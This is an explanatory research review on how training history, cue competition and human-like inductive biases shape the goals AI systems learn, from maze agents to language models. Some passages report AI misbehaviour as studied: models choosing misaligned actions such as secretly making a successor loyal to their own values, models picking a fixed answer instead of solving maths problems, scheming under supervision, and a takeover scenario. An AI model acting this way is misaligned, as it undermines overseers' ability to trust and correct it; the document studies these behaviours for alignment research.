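Language models don't always learn to rely on a confounded cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that could search or run code. A marker that accompanied factual questions in training later made agents search unnecessarily on maths problems, raising the search rate by 20 points on one set and 39 on another. A corresponding marker on maths problems in training had almost no effect on how often agents ran code for factual questions, although the two sets of training examples were equally unbalanced.

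Language models can also respond to an irrelevant cue without any special training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's path. People might make the same mistake, as they did with the princess in Dubey and colleagues' game. The model may well have learned from human writing that keys are usually worth having, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the key attracted it.

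## How earlier training shapes later goals

Developers usually train AI systems in stages. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to earn reward. If artificial learners show blocking, what they learn in one stage should limit what they learn in the next, and a system's training history should help predict its goals. There is some reason to expect blocking, because the cues in an example share one prediction error in gradient descent, as they do in Rescorla and Wagner's rule, and because in gradient starvation one cue can suppress another even within a single stage.

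### Two goals in a maze

Brown and Young studied agents that found their way through small mazes using only pictures. Each training maze had one goal object, such as a red cross, and the agent earned more reward for reaching it quickly. Goals were red, blue or black, and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Twelve agents each trained on one of these 12 goals. Copies of them then trained on a second goal, producing another 96 agents. Another 190 trained with distractors, objects that brought no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

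In the tests, each maze contained two objects and the agent could go to either. Brown and Young used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had pursued in training. Each agent ran through 100 mazes for every pair.

Training on a single goal doesn't determine how an agent should choose between two other objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the formula:

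P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B − score_A))

The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Among the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. This figure doesn't measure how well training history predicts preferences, because the scores came from each agent's own choices.

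In the 108 agents trained without distractors, preferences from the first stage of training persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses, and the two-stage agents showed the same pattern on average.

When the old and new goals shared a feature, agents also learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn about the shape. In some cases like this, the agent's reward didn't drop when the goal changed.

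### A rule for predicting preferences

Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million adjustable weights in an agent's network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one feature, and an object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The probability that the agent reaches a goal instead of wandering until time runs out is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)). Training increases the quantity:

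J = p + τ × h(p)

Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. The constant τ represents how far the agent falls short of reaching its goal every time. For each feature of the goal, the slope of J is:

(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p)

The slope is the same for the goal's colour and its shape, so both values rise by the same amount. They stop rising when v reaches 1/τ, which we can call the target. The slope is zero for features the goal doesn't have, so their values stay as they were. For each of the goal's two features, this gives:

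new value = old value + (target − goal's current value) / 2

If we plot the feature values as a point in space, this rule moves the point to the nearest place where the goal has its target value. Mathematicians call this a projection, so training on several goals in turn is a series of projections.

Suppose every value starts at 0 and the target is 1. An agent trains on red crosses and then on red rings.

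| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red crosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red rings only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, a red ring already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Red and ring share the remaining 0.5 equally, so ring ends up with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would have had without the first stage. Cross stays at 0.5 because the second stage had no crosses. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent would lean towards the cross, although its most recent training was on rings. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would lean towards the ring.

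If the second goal were a blue ring, all four features would end up at 0.5 in either order. The agents followed the same pattern. Reversing the stages could change their preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

The full model also allows features to differ in salience and to resemble one another. When it starts from zero with the values Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives cross 67% of the target and red 33%. Training on a red diamond gives red 56% and diamond 44%. The real agent trained on red crosses likewise mainly preferred crosses, and the one trained on red diamonds mainly preferred red. With the same values, the model also reproduces the inhibition. After training on red diamonds, training on red crosses leaves cross with only about 25% of the target.

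Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agents mostly followed colour. The ranking therefore probably depends on the network and the pictures.

### Why this is only partly blocking

Kamin's rats first learned about the noise alone, until it fully predicted the shock. If an agent could train on redness alone, the projection rule would give red the whole target of 1, and a later stage with red rings would teach the agent nothing about rings. But every object in Brown and Young's mazes has both a colour and a shape. If the two are equally salient, the first stage splits the value evenly between them, so red predicts only half of the second stage's target and the rule gives a blocking index of 0.5 instead of 1. The second stage also removes the first goal's shape, whereas Kamin kept the noise and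 added a light.

The experiment therefore tests cue competition between stages, but doesn't directly test blocking. Networks can become worse at learning anything new as training goes on, which might look like inhibition. Brown and Young controlled for this well by comparing agents whose two goals shared a feature with two-stage agents whose goals didn't. Both groups had the same amount of earlier training, so a general loss of learning ability wouldn't explain the difference.

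### How much the history predicts

Once fitted, the model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, using 57 settings shared by all 298 agents. For 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The figure was 79.03% when Brown and Young removed episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures include agents used to fit the model. On training histories not used to fit it, the model's average error, measured by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, rose only from 0.1513 to 0.1532, compared with 0.3679 for guessing.

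The model predicts better when it uses both of an agent's training goals, but knowing their order adds little. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.2041 and was right 77.28% of the time. A version that used both goals but ignored their order had an error of 0.1534, almost as low as the full model's, and was right 87.10% of the time. Order may add little partly because only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature. For the others, the simple projection rule predicts that order makes no difference.

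Chance may also explain some of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change which object an agent preferred. This matters less for averages over many agents than for individual cases such as the blue diamond and the red cross. All the agents used the same kind of convolutional network, the same training algorithm and the same kind of maze, with at most two stages.

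Other work also suggests that order matters less than how easy a feature is to learn. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature normally accounted for much more of the variation in a network's internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still dominated. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that features more common in the training data have a similar advantage. But a feature's share of the activity doesn't necessarily match its influence on behaviour, so this is only indirect evidence about goals.

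### Values in language models

Early training can have lasting effects in much larger systems too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. All the models then had the same further training, including safety training, and were asked to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The model trained on the invented documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on ordinary text.

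In one case, the effect of earlier training did not simply persist. Another model had read extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before the further training, it chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but afterwards it chose them less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

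The safety training also focused on misuse, such as toxic content, and much less on deception or power-seeking. The good effects may have lasted partly because little of the later training was relevant to them, just as the value of cross lasted when the second stage contained no crosses.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that values can persist because nothing challenges them. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better answer in each pair. The models acquired most of their opinions during fine-tuning, often very early. Standard preference training usually changed these opinions little, although one of three methods raised the average probability of a supportive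 answer about climate change by 0.27. The better and worse answers in the standard data mostly expressed similar opinions. When they created pairs whose answers expressed clearly different opinions, preference training could change a model's values.

A preference can also survive training that contradicts it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They used 11 mixtures of the two parties' answers to produce models with political preferences of different strengths. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed any of these preferences. Direct preference optimization, a common kind of preference training, left them almost unchanged when the mixture was even, and removed a strong preference only when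 a clear majority of the answers opposed it.

Some preferences persisted across every mixture when the training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. This is probably because a model with a strong preference gives nearly the same answer every time, so the rewards differ too little for it to learn much from them. The learning trap in the bee task was similar, in that players' own choices kept them from getting the feedback they needed.

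Models with similar preferences can also differ in how easily those preferences change. Liu and colleagues compared models that had favoured Republican answers since the first stage with models that were neutral at first and came to favour them later. The researchers tried five ways of changing the models' answers, some through the prompt and others by altering the weights. All five changed more answers in the initially neutral models. One prompt-based method flipped 10% of those models' answers, compared with 2% for the others. But the comparison grouped together models with a wide range of final preferences, so those that had favoured Republican answers from the start may simply have ended up with stronger preferences.

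### Learning within a prompt

Language models can also learn from their prompts without any change to their weights. If a prompt pairs a made-up word with a colour several times, the model can supply the colour the next time the word appears. Attention layers, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier in the input, make this possible. An attention layer converts each item into a *key*, which it uses to find the item later, and a *value*, which it retrieves.

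Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, tested whether such layers show blocking. In plain linear attention, the layer keeps a table of associations and strengthens the link between a key and a value every time they occur together. It has no prediction error, so it can't show blocking. A variant called *DeltaNet* stores only what the table didn't already predict:

change in S = β × kᵀ × (v − kS)

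S is the table, k the key, v the value and β the learning rate, while kS is the value the table currently predicts for that key. With the key as the cues present and the value as the outcome, this is exactly Rescorla and Wagner's rule. If the cues don't overlap and the layer represents a pair of cues as their sum, then after n trials with the first cue alone:

blocking index = 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 0.5 and three trials, the index is 0.875, as in the earlier worked example. It doesn't depend on how many joint trials follow.

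Real networks learn their own keys, which overlap. Qiao therefore trained small networks to recall pairs from a prompt, then gave them blocking tests that had not appeared in training. The main test resembled the B.D trials in Kruschke's table. It combined the blocked cue with a cue for a different outcome and measured which outcome the network's answer favoured. A separate test paired a cue five times with one outcome, then five times with a different outcome, and measured how much of the first association remained.

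| Type of attention | Blocking | Share of old association left |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.259 | 0.065 |
| Plain linear | 0.020 | 0.689 |
| Softmax | 0.006 | 0.676 |

Softmax attention is the standard kind in transformers. It keeps every earlier item and averages the values, giving more weight to items whose keys match better, so old and new associations exist side by side. DeltaNet mostly overwrites the old one. Its blocking was well below what the formula predicts, mainly because the trained network doesn't represent two cues together as the sum of their separate keys. (The two measures of blocking also use different scales.)

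Softmax attention can also bring back an association that seemed lost. Qiao paired a cue with an outcome in one context, then showed the cue alone in another. Much of the response returned when the first context did, as often happens in animals. In the networks with error-correcting layers, it mostly did not return.

Unlike people, DeltaNet doesn't show backward blocking. In Qiao's calculations, after trials with A and B together, trials with A alone leave the response to B at 0.5. MesaNet, a layer that refits all the pairs at once, lowers that response almost to zero. In this respect, MesaNet is closer to people than Rescorla and Wagner's rule is.

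The layers also have different generalization gradients. In linear attention, the response falls in a straight line as the similarity between keys decreases. In softmax attention, it is roughly an exponential function of similarity, as long as the response is not close to its maximum. For keys of length 1, similarity equals 1 minus half the squared distance, so:

response ∝ exp(−distance² / 2T)

where T is a constant that sets how quickly the response falls. Shepard's law has distance where this formula has distance squared. If one step halves the response under this formula, two steps leave a sixteenth of it, instead of the quarter that Shepard's law gives. These gradients come from calculations with simple versions of the layers, not from trained networks.

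We can't infer directly from these results which goals a system will acquire in training. The associations in Qiao's tests last only as long as the prompt, while training by gradient descent changes the weights and so affects everything the system does afterwards. These two kinds of learning are easy to confuse because DeltaNet's update within a prompt is also a step of gradient descent, applied to its temporary table. A transformer with softmax attention shows almost no blocking within a prompt, but cues can still compete during its training.

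Prompts can still affect which of two instructions or facts a model follows. If a prompt gives a fact and later corrects it, a DeltaNet layer should mostly replace the old version, while softmax attention should retain both. Some recent language models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine softmax with error-correcting layers, but Qiao tested only networks with one or two layers. Larger models also have prior knowledge, and *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (Kolling, Vo and Toneva, 2025) found signs that new pairs compete with that knowledge.

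### Unlearning a simple rule

Early training on a simple rule can also make other features harder to learn about later. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this using cartoon bugs with three features. One feature correctly classified six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. This is the Type V structure from Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's experiment.

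In the first experiment, 207 people each saw 240 bugs. Over time, the exceptions became more common for one group, became rarer for another, and stayed equally common for a third. Every group saw each bug equally often overall. The researchers also trained one small network on each person's exact sequence. The table gives the share of learners whose answers in the final test best fitted the full rule with its exceptions.

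| Exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Increasingly rare | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Both people and networks tended to apply the simple rule first, even to the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues had chosen the networks' learning rate and noise level to match people's accuracy, so some of the resemblance is expected.

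The group that did best had also seen the most exceptions just before the test. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave every network an extra block with the constant mixture. This reduced the benefit of meeting exceptions later and eliminated the disadvantage of meeting them early, which suggests that the disadvantage came from forgetting. The researchers ran this check only on the networks, so the results for people may still partly reflect how recently they had seen the exceptions.

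In the second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to classify different bugs using either a one-feature rule or an XOR rule. They then learned the original task, with exceptions either mixed in throughout or gradually becoming more common. After the one-feature rule, the gradual order raised the share of people using the full rule at the end of training from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the XOR rule, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. People whose response times suggested they had focused more narrowly on the one relevant feature also benefited more from the gradual order.

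The networks showed a similar difference, and Rubruck and colleagues looked inside them for the cause. After learning a one-feature rule, a network represented the eight bugs almost entirely along a single line, so differences in the other two features barely affected the representation. These weak signals then produced only small changes in the weights. Later training with many exceptions helped the network separate the bugs again. When the researchers froze the layer that represents the bugs, the gradual order still helped, but equally after either kind of pretraining.

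People also learn slowly about blocked cues, which is part of the evidence for learned attention. Ordinary gradient descent made these networks less responsive to features they hadn't needed, even though the networks had no separate mechanism for attention. Brown and Young's model keeps each feature's salience fixed across stages, so it would not predict this effect. If the same thing happens in agents, an agent trained for a long time on a simple goal may learn a more complex goal more slowly than the projection rule predicts.

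## The case for giving AI systems human biases

If early training limits what a system learns later, designers have good reason to care which biases it starts with. Some researchers think AI systems should have human biases because people choose the training examples, and a learner that shares their biases is more likely to interpret those examples as the designers intended. This argument doesn't depend on people being especially good at finding the relevant cue.

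### Sharing the designer's biases

Someone who teaches by example rarely thinks of every rule that fits the examples. They vary the features they expect a learner to confuse with the right one and leave the rest alone. A parent who says "dog" as a Dalmatian runs by doesn't explain that the word means the whole animal and not just its front half, because the second meaning never occurs to them. It seldom occurs to the child either, so the omission does no harm. Designers of AI systems leave similar gaps, and a system with different biases from a human's may learn a rule that they never thought to exclude.

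Bayes' rule shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose a designer imagines a learner with the designer's own prior, and the real learner has a different one but agrees on how probable each rule makes the examples. Then:

learner's odds = odds the designer expects × (learner's prior odds / designer's prior odds)

Suppose the designer finds "triangle" 19 times as plausible a meaning for "zib" as "red thing", while the learner initially favours "red thing" by 4 to 1. Red triangles fit both meanings, so they don't change either set of odds. However many the learner sees, the designer expects it to favour "triangle" by 19 to 1 and may see no need for further examples, but it still favours "red thing" by 4 to 1. If the designer adds one blue triangle labelled "zib", and speakers misname things one time in twenty, the designer expects odds of 361 to 1 for "triangle". The learner reaches only 4.75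 to 1, which leaves a 17% chance that "zib" means "red thing". A learner with the designer's prior would have reached the odds the designer expected.

The agents that learned to find a yellow line in a maze differed from people in this way. Some of them used only the green part of each pixel's colour. A designer who sees yellow as a single colour would be unlikely to think of adding examples to rule that out.

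*Understanding and Aligning a Human-like Inductive Bias with Cognitive Science* (2023), a review of research on the idea, extends it beyond single tasks. Its author suspects that a system with human-like biases will also generalize in human-like ways elsewhere, and one with machine-like biases in machine-like ways. The author calls this an intuition and is unsure how it would directly help solve alignment problems.

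The Human Inductive Bias Project started from human character rather than human perception. In *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning*, Ka Wang Pang explains that people have properties such as trust, honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) that future AI systems should have too. Pang looked for connections between deep learning and human learning using Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes brains as reducing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. The British research agency ARIA funded the work, and Pang has completed it and submitted the results. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in Shallow Review's directory of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of about four people work full time on this general approach.

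Some alignment researchers go further and treat people as the best available evidence about how a mind comes to care about anything in the world. Some people care about diamonds, for example. Evolution probably didn't give them that desire directly, so something about how people learn must have produced it, and researchers can hope to find out what. A theory about idealized agents, by contrast, may describe a mechanism that doesn't exist. Critics reply that people behave well towards one another partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that many care little about animals much weaker than themselves. Supporters answer that some people do care about animals, and that researchers could study how they came to care.

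This argument concerns the whole process by which people acquire values, not just a preference for shape or for distinct objects. The experiments so far have mostly tested those narrower biases.

### Can a system acquire a human bias?

Designers can use the shared-bias argument only if they can give a system a human bias. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, with 4 × 4 boards of red and white tiles. They first measured which patterns people expect. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and had to say that tile's colour, assuming a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile covered. The boards that came up most often in this chain were the ones people found most natural.

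The researchers trained a neural network to predict covered tiles on these boards with over 99% accuracy, then had it generate control boards in the same way. The two sets had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles, but the network's choices had shaped the control boards.

People and an agent then played a game on these boards. The player starts with one red tile showing and tries to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white tiles as possible. People did better on the boards that came from people. The agent did better on the control boards, even though it had been trained only on the boards that came from people. Training on examples that reflected human expectations therefore wasn't enough to give the agent those expectations.

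Kumar and colleagues next gave agents a second task during training, which was to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board:

total loss = game loss + c × description loss

The constant c sets how much the second task counts. Some descriptions came from people, who often used abstract ideas such as lines, shapes and letters. Others listed only the row and column of every red tile. The researchers also used short computer programs that drew the boards, with or without a library of reusable parts that the program-writing system had built from earlier solutions. They trained 15 agents in each condition.

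| What the agent also learned to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
| A list of the red tiles | Control boards |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Programs without a library | No significant difference |
| People's descriptions | Boards from people |
| Programs with a library | Boards from people |

People's descriptions improved the agents' play on the boards from people but made it worse on the control boards than with no descriptions (p = 0.021). This decline is good evidence that the agents acquired a bias and didn't simply become better players. The contrast with the lists also suggests that abstract descriptions matter more than words themselves. But the experiment measured performance, not goals. Every agent earned points for red tiles, and no test distinguished that goal from another.

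*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with photographs, which aimed to make image models' similarity judgments match people's. When *Nature* published the work in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems.

The method uses a simple test in which someone sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. A model can take the test too, because it represents each picture as a list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives a similarity s. For pictures i, j and k:

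P(k is the odd one out) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) + exp(sᵢₖ / τ) + exp(sⱼₖ / τ)]

The more alike i and j are, the more likely the model is to pick k. The constant τ sets how strongly similarity affects that choice.

The researchers first adjusted one model, the teacher, to match people's choices on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. It matched those choices 61.7% of the time, and the most any model could reach was about 67% because people disagreed with each other. The researchers then ran the teacher on a much larger set of photographs and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities, while keeping their weights from moving too far from the original values.

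Suppose a model with τ = 1 gives a lizard and a leaf a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0. It picks the dog as the odd one out with probability 0.67 and the leaf with probability 0.24. If the teacher's first two similarities are swapped, it picks the dog with probability 0.24 and the leaf with probability 0.67. Training uses the difference of 0.42, a kind of prediction error, to move the lizard closer to the dog and further from the leaf.

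Before the extra training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them nearer to other animals. The researchers also collected new judgements from 473 people. On comparisons between broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The adjusted models agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual people did (62%).

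The new similarities also helped with other tasks. When models had to learn categories from one labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. It also rose when the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of the same category. On a set of photographs that image models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. These results fit the idea that human-like similarities reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds and textures. But the models were classifying pictures rather than pursuing goals, and a model can classify more accurately without changing how it chooses between two cues that always appear together in training.

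Machines can benefit from exploring the way people do. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people arranged foods to discover a customer's tastes. Only two of the foods' dimensions affected the reward. Participants tended to test one dimension at a time, and the more they did so, the more likely they were to get a full score.

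Zhu and colleagues built this habit into a system that recommends films, music or beauty products. It groups descriptive tags with similar meanings into dimensions, such as genre or mood. For each recommendation, it chooses a few promising dimensions, then features within them, then an item with those features. The user's response changes the system's estimates at all three levels, so it also learns about other items with the same features.

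The researchers measured *regret*, the reward lost by not recommending the best item. Adding the method to two neural-network algorithms reduced total regret by 4.5% to 31% over 10,000 recommendations. With a simpler linear algorithm, it reduced regret by 32% for films but made no significant difference for music or beauty products. Grouping the films themselves, instead of their features, helped much less.

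This was a test of efficiency. The new method changed only the order in which the system tried things, and the reward defined the same goal with or without it. Exploring this way could have led the system into the same learning trap as people in the bee task, since it gets no feedback on items it never recommends. Regret would include any reward lost to such a trap, so any losses were evidently too small to cancel the benefit.

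### Watching the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test of goals. Its agents play video games but can't act directly on the pixels. One component lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour, and a second calculates relations between them, such as distance, using functions that people wrote in advance. A small neural network uses these relations to learn which actions earn reward. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that a person can read. The design builds in the assumption that the world consists of distinct objects, which seems to have helped people a great deal in Dubey and colleagues' video game.

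In nine Atari games, these agents did about as well as ordinary ones or better. But the decision tree for Pong showed that the agent followed the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The paddle's height has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's, and the ball flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more dependable cue. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both their agents and ordinary ones did no better than random play.

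Dividing the screen into objects therefore didn't lead the agent to the right object, though it did let people see the mistake. The researchers then removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects. Agents trained without it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. This improvement came from a person's judgement about Pong specifically, not from a general human bias, and the person had to know what was wrong before correcting it.

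Delfosse and colleagues call the original problem goal misalignment, but it is a doubtful example of goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, because the agent must competently pursue another goal. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle loses the information it needs when the paddle disappears, and playing at a random level isn't competent. The version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving is a better test because an agent could line up perfectly with the opponent and miss the ball. But we can't tell from the agents' low scores whether they lined up with the opponent.

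The object lists were also almost perfect, because they came from the game's memory. When the researchers left 5% of objects off the lists and blurred positions, versions of the agents that kept their neural networks did noticeably worse in only one game.

### When the obvious goal is the wrong one

A human bias helps only if designers usually intend the goal that people find most obvious. Suppose two cues are confounded, and the one more salient to people is the intended one in a share p of tasks. A human-like learner picks the salient cue with probability h, and some other learner picks it with probability m. The human-like learner's advantage, in the share of tasks where it learns the intended goal, is:

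advantage = (h − m) × (2p − 1)

If a human-like learner choosing between two cues picks people's favourite 90% of the time, and that cue is the intended one in 80% of tasks, the learner is right 74% of the time. A learner that picks each cue half the time is right 50% of the time. If people's favourite cue is the intended one in only 30% of tasks, the human-like learner's accuracy falls to 34%, while the other learner's stays at 50%. The human bias lowers accuracy whenever people's favourite cue is the intended one in fewer than half of tasks.

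Supporters can reply that p should be high, because designers are people and tend to set goals that people can easily pick out. A designer who wants something less obvious will often realize this and add clarifying examples, as a teacher would for a student. The same reply applies to the game in which everyone walked straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards, because a designer who wanted players to find those rewards would know that the princess was a distraction.

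But a designer who knows that the right cue is subtle may still not notice an obvious one that always accompanies it. Suppose doctors train a system to recognize a disease from a faint texture in scans, and every training scan that shows the disease also shows a large, harmless shadow. A system with human biases would probably learn to look for the shadow instead. Human biases also offer little guidance in fields where nobody yet knows which cues matter, such as the search for a new kind of drug.

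Another objection is that giving AI systems human biases would also give them human errors, such as the habit of relying on one feature when two are needed. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five weaknesses in the human supervision that AI training depends on. Some human biases are also prejudices that machines should not share. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has many flaws and varies between people and cultures. They suggest that future work should look for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections.

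That is sensible advice for improving accuracy, but it weakens the shared-bias argument, because a learner without its designer's errors will sometimes generalize in ways the designer doesn't expect. Whether this is a problem depends on what the system is learning. If a designer wrongly believes that all six-legged bees are dangerous, a learner that disagrees is right, because the danger doesn't depend on what the designer believes. But if the designer is teaching the system which outcomes to pursue, the designer's intention is the standard, and a learner that finds a cleverer rule in the same examples has learned the wrong goal. The case for copying human biases, including the flawed ones, is therefore stronger for goals than for facts. Yet most of the experiments tested something closer to facts, such as where the red tiles were or which pictures showed the same kind of animal.

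### What models may already have learned from text

Large language models learn from human writing, so they may already have many human biases. If so, adding them deliberately would achieve little. Carlsmith (2025) makes a related point about motives in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that a model needs concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training just to predict human text. Training can then use those concepts to shape the model's motives. Evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because early humans had no concept of genes. Carlsmith adds that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

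Learning from text has not always produced human-like judgements. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes language as "a vast reservoir of human concepts", but reports that a language model of the time wasn't good at inferring rules from examples by itself. The researchers had to train a small additional network on people's judgements to give the system a human-like prior. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two versions of Google's Gemini, which had learned from both text and images. Gemini's odd-one-out choices matched people's about as well as, or slightly better than, those of the better image models, but clearly less well than those of the adjusted models. The newer version was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may have narrowed the gap.

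A model that can use the intended rule won't necessarily keep using it. Mishra and colleagues found that some models that could solve maths problems learned to choose option A instead of solving them. If a strong model already shares many human concepts, designers may therefore gain more from preserving those concepts during later training than from adding new ones.

### From colour and shape to motives

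AI safety researchers who study goal misgeneralization worry most about broad motives, such as a tendency to *scheme*, meaning to behave well under supervision in order to pursue other aims later. A preference for shape over colour isn't obviously related to this. In a 2025 discussion of how language models generalize, one participant doubted that research on inductive bias, which usually deals with much simpler properties, could explain something like scheming. The researcher whose plans were being discussed agreed that scheming is a higher-level property and preferred to study broad tendencies directly, but thought any theory of them should at least be consistent with what we know about simpler cases.

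There is some reason to expect that the way models learn simple preferences is connected to the way they learn broad ones. The same training process produces both, and training examples can fit more than one preference of either kind. A model that behaves honestly in training could have learned to be honest or to seem honest, much as an agent could have learned to get the coin or to go right when the coin is always on the right. Understanding why training favours easily extracted cues, or why an early goal makes a later one harder to learn, might help predict which motive a model acquires.

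Giving a model a human preference in a simple case might not give it a human preference in a complicated one. A shape bias affects what a learner perceives, while scheming requires a system to represent its own situation, predict how its supervisors will respond and plan over time. People who have a shape bias can still deceive others.

The experiments on human-like biases tested transfer only to similar tasks, so they are not conclusive. The agents that learned from people's descriptions played the same game on the same kind of board. The adjusted image models improved on many new sets of pictures, but all the new tasks were visual. A response to a simple cue can also look like a motive, as when Mishra and colleagues' model seemed to prefer violence but was only favouring option A.

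Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they have learned human-like similarities. They would then train both copies on the same examples that fit two broad goals, such as giving accurate answers and giving answers the user already believes. If the human-like copy learned the intended goal more often, that would be evidence that simple biases affect broad ones. If both copies learned the same goal, supporters would need to look for a different kind of human-likeness.

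*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers hypothetical AI systems that learn much as brains do, and takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for designing them. It argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like systems probably are too. Because this argument starts with motives, it doesn't have to infer anything about motives from perception. But the paper also says that how to write code that would produce such motives is an unsolved problem.

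Human drives may also be less trustworthy on their own than this argument assumes. *Alignment is social* points out that getting self-interested people to act for the good of others is the basic alignment problem of human societies. Voudouris and colleagues note that social norms and institutions make it safe enough to delegate tasks to people, and that AI systems lack these constraints. A system with human drives but without such constraints would resemble a person with unusual power, and people with that much power don't always behave well.

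### How human-like a safe system needs to be

The case for human biases becomes more urgent if any difference from human values would be disastrous. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives. In their view, a system far more intelligent than people could then take over the world and reshape it to satisfy those drives, leaving almost nothing that people value.

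Carlsmith accepts that such drives are plausible and that they would be disastrous in a system with unlimited power to pursue its own long-term aims. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, escape or seize control. These refusals rule out actions directly, so the system doesn't need to share all of our hopes for the future. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would make, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training data. Similarly, a safe system needs to behave acceptably in the dangerous situations it actually meets, even if it would behave strangely in others.

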